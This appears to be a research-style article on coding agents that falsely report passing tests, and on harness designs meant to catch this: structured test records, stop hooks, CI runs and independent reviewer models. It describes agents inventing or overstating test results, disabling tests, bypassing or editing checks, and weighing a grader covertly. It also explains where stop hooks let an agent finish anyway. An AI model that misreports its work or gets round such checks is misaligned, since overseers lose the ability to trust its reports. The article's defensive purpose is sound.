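Transluce deliberately leaves intent out of its definition. An agent that invents a test result can receive a severe flag even if nothing in the session shows what it believed, so the 1.8% is not a rate of lying. A model can invent a number the same way it produces any other plausible text, without any sign that it has compared the number with the facts. In Greenblatt's experience, Anthropic's models gave extremely misleading reports on very hard tasks but did not lie directly and with obvious intent.

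Several observations would help to separate the two possibilities:

| Observation | If the agent is mistaken | If it knows the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning before the report | Treats the tests as passed | Records that they failed or never finished |
| A clearer test result | Fewer false reports | Little change |
| A warning that a program will compare the report with the trace | Little change | Fewer false reports |
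| A direct question, with no further tool calls | Repeats the claim | May correct it |

The agent's reasoning would be the strongest evidence of whether it knew its claim was unverified. If in the billing project it wrote "the log stops at 80 tests, but I'll say the suite passed" and then told the user that all 240 tests pass, that would show it knew in this one case. If its reasoning didn't mention the missing tests, we still couldn't tell whether it knew, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 includes preliminary evidence that the model can take a grader into account without mentioning it.

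The other observations need careful experiments. A warning might make an agent read its output more carefully, which would reduce honest mistakes too. To limit this effect, researchers could give the model a finished trace and have it write only the report, varying the warning and the clarity of the result separately. A direct question may also prompt the model to look back at a result it had overlooked, so a correct answer shows that the information was available, but not that the model used it when writing the report.

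Some cases may fit neither description. Greenblatt suspects that much of the behaviour comes from learned habits and motivated reasoning, in which a model finds reasons to believe that its work is finished. Such an agent might sincerely describe a failure as unrelated to its edit. Its reasoning would look like an honest mistake, and the difference would show only over many reports, where its excuses would always support the conclusion that the work was finished.

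## Designing tools and checks that report what was verified

Developers who use a coding agent usually can't retrain its model, but they can change what the agent receives after a test run, what happens when it tries to finish, and who checks its work afterwards. Researchers have rarely measured how much these changes reduce false claims about tests, so the arguments for most of them rely on how they work and on studies of related problems.

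### A test tool that returns a record

An agent normally runs tests through a general-purpose shell, which returns whatever the command prints. A harness can instead offer a dedicated tool that runs the required check or a named subset, waits for the test runner to finish and returns a record with fixed fields. Because the tool starts the test runner directly, the agent can't add an ampersand, pipe or semicolon that would replace the runner's exit status. The tool can also set a time limit that suits the suite.

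Suppose the agent has corrected `statements.py`, so that all 240 tests in the billing project would pass. Three different calls would return these records:

| Field | Full run | Full run with a two-minute limit | Pricing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | `a1` | `a2` | `a3` |
| Command | `pytest` | `pytest` | `pytest -k pricing` |
| Source hash, before and after | `7c1e`, `7c1e` | `7c1e`, `7c1e` | `7c1e`, `7c1e` |
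| Start | 14:00:00 | 14:10:00 | 14:20:00 |
| End | 14:06:00 | 14:12:00 | 14:20:27 |
| Exit status | 0 | 143, stopped at the limit | 0 |
| Tests required | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Tests collected | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Tests selected | 240 | 240 | 18 |
| Passed | 240 | 80 | 18 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skipped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label | Full pass | No verdict | Partial pass |

A check can detect incomplete runs by comparing test counts. If the passed, failed and skipped tests don't add up to the number selected, the run stopped early. If the number selected is below the number required, the run was partial. The required number has to come from a stored list, because otherwise an agent could lower it by deleting a failing test.

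The tool doesn't have to extract these numbers from text meant for people. Many test runners can write a machine-readable report, often in a format called JUnit XML, after a test framework for Java. On the edit that breaks three tests, `pytest --junitxml=report.xml` would write something like this:

```xml
<testsuite name="pytest" tests="240" failures="3" errors="0" skipped="0" time="361.20">
  <testcase classname="test_statements" name="test_monthly_total" time="0.41">
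    <failure message="assert 1999 == 2000">...</failure>
  </testcase>
  ...
</testsuite>
```

The file has an entry for every test that ran, so a program can read the counts and the names of the failures directly. But it doesn't contain the source hash, and pytest leaves deselected tests out of it. A run of the 18 pricing tests produces `tests="18"` and doesn't list the other 222. pytest also writes the file only at the end, so a killed run may leave an older report in place. The tool should delete any existing report before each run and add the missing fields.

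Somebody has to write and maintain this tool for every test runner the project uses. An agent with shell access can also bypass it. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes agents that improve programs over many attempts. Their instructions make the checking command the only shell command they should run for an attempt, require exactly one record per attempt, and define success solely by the checker's result. A model can still ignore such instructions, so removing its means of bypassing the tool would be safer.

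An agent with write access may also alter tests or replace the checking program, as *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) warns. The list of required tests and the tool's settings should therefore be stored outside the agent's workspace. In a review pipeline that Jarmak runs, the gate reads its rules from the project's base branch, so a proposed change can't weaken the rules used to check it. If the rules are missing, the gate fails instead of applying an empty set, which would accept every change.

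### Indeterminate results and numbered attempts

Jarmak's acceptance record ties each decision to specific versions of the code, the checker and the environment. Its status can be accepted, rejected or indeterminate. Somebody has to change the code after a rejection and rerun the check after an indeterminate result.

Other work makes the same distinction. The rubric in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* labels checks that didn't finish or gave nothing usable as `no_effective_result`. The RLOps survey separates a valid negative verdict from a failed attempt to verify, because a broken environment can otherwise make a correct answer look wrong during training.

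A checker can also run to the end without catching the errors it should. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checking programs for agent tasks, tests some of these programs before delivering them and labels the outcomes "usable", "crash", "no signal" or "not determinable". "No signal" means that the program passed a candidate known to be wrong. Before relying on a new test tool, developers could similarly run it on the broken billing program and confirm that it reports three failures.

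In Jarmak's scheme, every rerun of a check gets its own identifier, even if the code hasn't changed. Without one, a harness that reruns a failing suite until it passes can hide a real fault. Suppose an edit introduces a timing error that makes one test fail in 70% of runs. The chance of at least one clean pass in k independent runs is

1 − 0.7^k,

which is 30% for one run, 66% for three and 83% for five. If the harness keeps only the last result, the user sees "240 passed" and never learns about the failures before it. Retrying until a pass selects for luck, and Jarmak compares it to drawing many candidates and keeping the best one.

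Retries are still useful when the machine caused the failure. Jarmak accepts them if the record shows that the code and the checker stayed the same and the environment differed. For the billing project, a sensible rule would let the harness rerun the suite after a timeout, up to a fixed number of attempts, but keep any failed test on the record until somebody explains it. The extra bookkeeping adds little work. The main risk is that people get used to "indeterminate" results and start treating them as passes.

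### Stop hooks

A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in a session. A stop hook runs when the agent tries to finish, so it can run the required check even if the agent has not.

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a stop hook in Claude Code that exits with status 2 prevents the agent from finishing, and its error output goes to the model as the reason. OpenAI documents a `Stop` hook for Codex that runs in every turn and can make the agent continue by returning the decision "block" (*Codex CLI Hooks After GA*, 2026). GitHub's *CLI hooks reference* describes an equivalent for Copilot's command-line agent called `agentStop`. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* lists `AfterAgent`, which can force a retry or halt the agent.

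The obvious hook command, plain `pytest`, doesn't work in Claude Code. pytest returns 1 when tests fail, but Claude Code treats a status of 1 with ordinary text output as an error in the hook and lets the agent finish. The hook would block after an interrupted run, for which pytest returns 2, but not after three failures. Google's *Hooks reference* gives Gemini CLI a similar rule, under which 2 blocks and any other nonzero status only produces a warning. A script has to translate the status:

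```bash
#!/bin/bash
cd "$(git rev-parse --show-toplevel)"
pytest > /tmp/check.log 2>&1
code=$?
if [ "$code" -ne 0 ]; then
  echo "Required check did not pass"
  echo "pytest returned $code:" >&2
  tail -n 5 /tmp/check.log >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

Two lines prevent less obvious mistakes. The `cd` line moves to the top of the checkout that the agent is using, so that pytest doesn't run only the tests in a subfolder. Claude Code's variable for the project folder wouldn't work if the agent has moved to a separate worktree, because the variable still points to the original copy. The first `echo` line prevents Claude Code from mistaking a test failure for a broken hook. Claude Code treats status 2 as a broken hook if the script prints nothing to standard output and its error text mentions a missing file, which the output of a failing test could easily do.

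Even a correct stop hook doesn't guarantee that the check passed:

- Claude Code cancels a hook after ten minutes by default and then lets the agent finish. The billing suite fits, but a forty-minute suite needs a higher limit. A setting that makes other hooks block when they fail has no effect on stop hooks.
- After a stop hook has blocked the agent eight times in a row, Claude Code ends the turn anyway. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool.
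- The hook doesn't run if the user interrupts the agent.

The hook also runs after every response, even the answer to a simple question, and each run of the billing suite takes six minutes. A script can avoid most of this delay by saving a hash of the source code from the last passing run and skipping the tests if the hash hasn't changed.

The hook can help with background jobs too, because its input lists those still running. In a `claude -p` session, a script could keep the agent from finishing while `pytest` is on that list. In an interactive session, it could let the turn end, since Claude Code notifies the agent when the job is done.

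A stop hook protects the code better than it protects the report, because it runs after the agent has written its message, which may already claim without evidence that all tests pass. The hook receives that message, so a script could compare it with the test result, but the script would need the same rules or judge model as any other checker.

Claude Code can also use a model as the hook. With a prompt hook, a model judges once whether the agent should stop, but it can't run the tests. An agent hook, which Anthropic calls experimental, starts a helper agent to investigate. Anthropic's example tells the helper to run the test suite and gives it two minutes, which is too short for the billing project.

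### Spotify's verification loops

Spotify uses background agents to change thousands of software components, mostly without a person watching. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* ranks the ways this can go wrong. Failing to produce a pull request is a minor annoyance. If the pull request fails the automated checks, an engineer has to decide whether to repair half-broken code. The worst case is a pull request that passes the checks but does the wrong thing, because reviewers can easily miss it among thousands of changes.

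Spotify gives its coding agent a single tool for verifying its work, without telling it what the tool runs. The tool chooses checks based on the project's contents. For example, if it finds a `pom.xml` file, it runs the checks for Maven, a Java build system. It returns only the most relevant error messages after a failure and a very short message after a success. All the relevant checks run again before the agent opens a pull request, and with Claude Code a stop hook triggers them. If one fails, the pull request isn't opened and the user gets an error message.

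With this, the agent no longer has to make several decisions, including which command to type and how to read the output. An outdated test command in the project's instructions would do no harm if the agent never had to use it. Spotify found the output parsing very effective but tedious to build. A very short success message can hide a partial run if it omits the number of tests. A message such as "240 of 240 passed" is nearly as short and includes the count.

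After these checks, a judge model compares the code change with the original request. Spotify added it because some agents did more than the user asked, such as refactoring code or disabling flaky tests, and disabling tests turns a full run into a partial one. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected course in half of those.

Spotify had not evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many of those vetoes were wrong. The article says that without these loops, agents often produce code that doesn't work, but it gives no controlled comparison. The checks ran only on Linux machines with one type of processor, so they couldn't cover Spotify's iPhone apps, which need a Mac.

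### A fresh run outside the agent's workspace

Continuous integration, or CI, is a service that runs a project's checks on a separate machine when somebody proposes a change. It usually starts from a clean copy of the submitted code, which avoids many of the problems in an agent's own workspace, such as an outdated installed copy, leftover servers or an edit made during the run. The people who decide whether to merge also see the CI status directly, so they don't have to rely on the agent's summary.

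*Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults in software services, shows why an outside check is useful. In one experiment, the researchers changed a database task so that an external process restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent still reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 runs, and checks of the actual outcome failed all 11. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

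Each of the 11 agents based its report on a real test write to the database, which happened to succeed before the fault returned. A later check on the same database could therefore have been enough to correct the report. The researchers built this trap deliberately and used one configuration, so the 11 cases don't show how often agents make this mistake.

CI can also time out, give inconsistent results or run only a filtered set of tests, and it protects users only if the project waits for the result before merging. Many of the pull requests described at the beginning were merged without any automated check. CI results arrive after the agent's message, so an agent that relies on CI should say that the full suite hasn't run yet.

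### Reviewers that run their own checks

A second model can review the work before the user gets it. Zhang and colleagues compared this kind of review with three ways of making the agent check its own work. They tested 17 designs on seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model attempted about 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, normally three times per design.

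The reviewer, which the study calls a critic, was always Qwen3.7-Plus. It started without the agent's conversation, received the task and the code changes, and had shell access to the agent's sandbox. In some designs it also received the record of the session. It was instructed to run the delivered program and not to trust the agent's claims or assume the code worked because it looked correct. If the reviewer objected, the agent received the findings and had one chance to revise.

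Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Type of check | Designs | Change on Terminal-Bench, in points | Change on SWE-bench Verified, in points | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Message when the agent tries to finish | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 for designs that reject the work |
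| Independent reviewer | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

Without an added check, the models solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench attempts and 70.9% of those on SWE-bench Verified. The reviewer was the most dependable addition, but the score still fell in 5 of the 56 combinations of model, benchmark and review design. Those drops were small, and a single run can move a model's score by about one point.

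In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in lines containing an IP address. Without a reviewer, the model finished after 39 of its own tests passed, but its solution failed. In another run, a reviewer ran its own test on a line where the date came before the address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent corrected the pattern and passed. Rerunning the agent's own tests would probably not have found this mistake.

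The low cost depends partly on the choice of reviewer. Per output token, Qwen3.7-Plus costs less than a quarter as much as the two larger Qwen models, but about four times as much as DeepSeek V4-Flash. On Terminal-Bench, more reviewing raised the success rate slightly, from 62.7% at $0.47 per attempt with one reviewer to 65.8% at $0.62 with four. Four successive rounds reached 66.1% but cost $0.77, mainly because the agent had to resume work after each objection. For Kimi-K2.7-Code, however, a second round lowered the score from 60.7% to 58.3%.

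#### Wrong rejections

A check can also reject correct work. Three of the finishing designs did this systematically by telling the agent that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no such check had run. On Terminal-Bench, agents changed files after 86% to 96% of the rejections in one of these designs, and the typical model took another 12 to 19 steps.

Average scores still rose, so the extra work fixed more than it broke. But Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench with one version of the false rejection. Users and models also learn to distrust a checker that falsely rejects work. A stop hook that runs the real test suite avoids this problem because it reports actual failures. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a hook, so their results for finishing messages are weak evidence of how it would perform.

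Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the independent reviewer rejected correct work. To find out, they would have to grade each solution before the review and count the objections to correct ones. The reviewer probably rejected some correct work because it was instructed to withhold approval if a test was inconclusive. Its final verdict can only be true or false, so work it could not check is reported as not done. An indeterminate status would distinguish unchecked work from unfinished work.

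The study measured whether agents solved tasks, not whether their reports were accurate. In the standard design, nobody reviewed the agent's revision after an objection, so the reviewer's findings applied to an earlier version, much as test results do when an agent edits the code after the run.

### Staged checks for slow suites

An agent can run only the relevant tests after each edit and the full suite once before it hands over the work, which addresses the usual objection that full test runs take too long. If it makes ten edits to the billing program, running the full suite after each one takes an hour. Running the 18 pricing tests after each edit instead takes about four and a half minutes in total, and the final full run brings that to ten and a half. If the full run exposes the three broken monthly statements, the agent needs another six minutes to rerun the suite after correcting them.

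| Stage | What runs | Time per run | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each edit | `pytest -k pricing` | 27 seconds | The 18 selected tests pass |
| Before handover | `pytest` | 6 minutes | All 240 tests pass on the delivered version |
| After submission | The same suite in CI | 6 minutes plus set-up | All 240 tests pass on a clean copy |

Checks during the work may save effort elsewhere. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, reminders to run the code reduced the models' output by 14% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by 7% to 10% on SWE-bench Verified. Average scores rose with every reminder design except one on SWE-bench Verified.

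Claude Code can automate the first stage with a hook that runs tests in the background after each edit. In Anthropic's example, the hook reports the result to the model in a later turn, with a message such as "Tests passed after editing" and the file name. The agent can keep editing while the tests run, so the result may not apply to the current code. Test runs can also overlap, and the hook can't stop the agent from finishing. The hook is useful for early warnings, but a check before handover has to wait for its result.

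Some suites take hours, and then even one full run before handover may be impractical. The project can accept a safe selection of tests as its required check, or the agent can hand over the work with a partial result and leave the full suite to CI. In the second case, its report might read:

> I ran `pytest test_pricing.py` on the version I am handing over, and all 12 tests passed. I have not run the other 228 tests in the suite since my last edit.

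This sentence gives the version, the command, the result and what is missing. An agent could use ImpasseBench's `verified=false` field to record that the work is unverified, and the benchmark's escalation tool to ask for help, but neither replaces these details. The harness can also fill in the sentence from the test record and attach it to the agent's message. The model could still describe its work too favourably, but the user would have the correct test counts next to the description.
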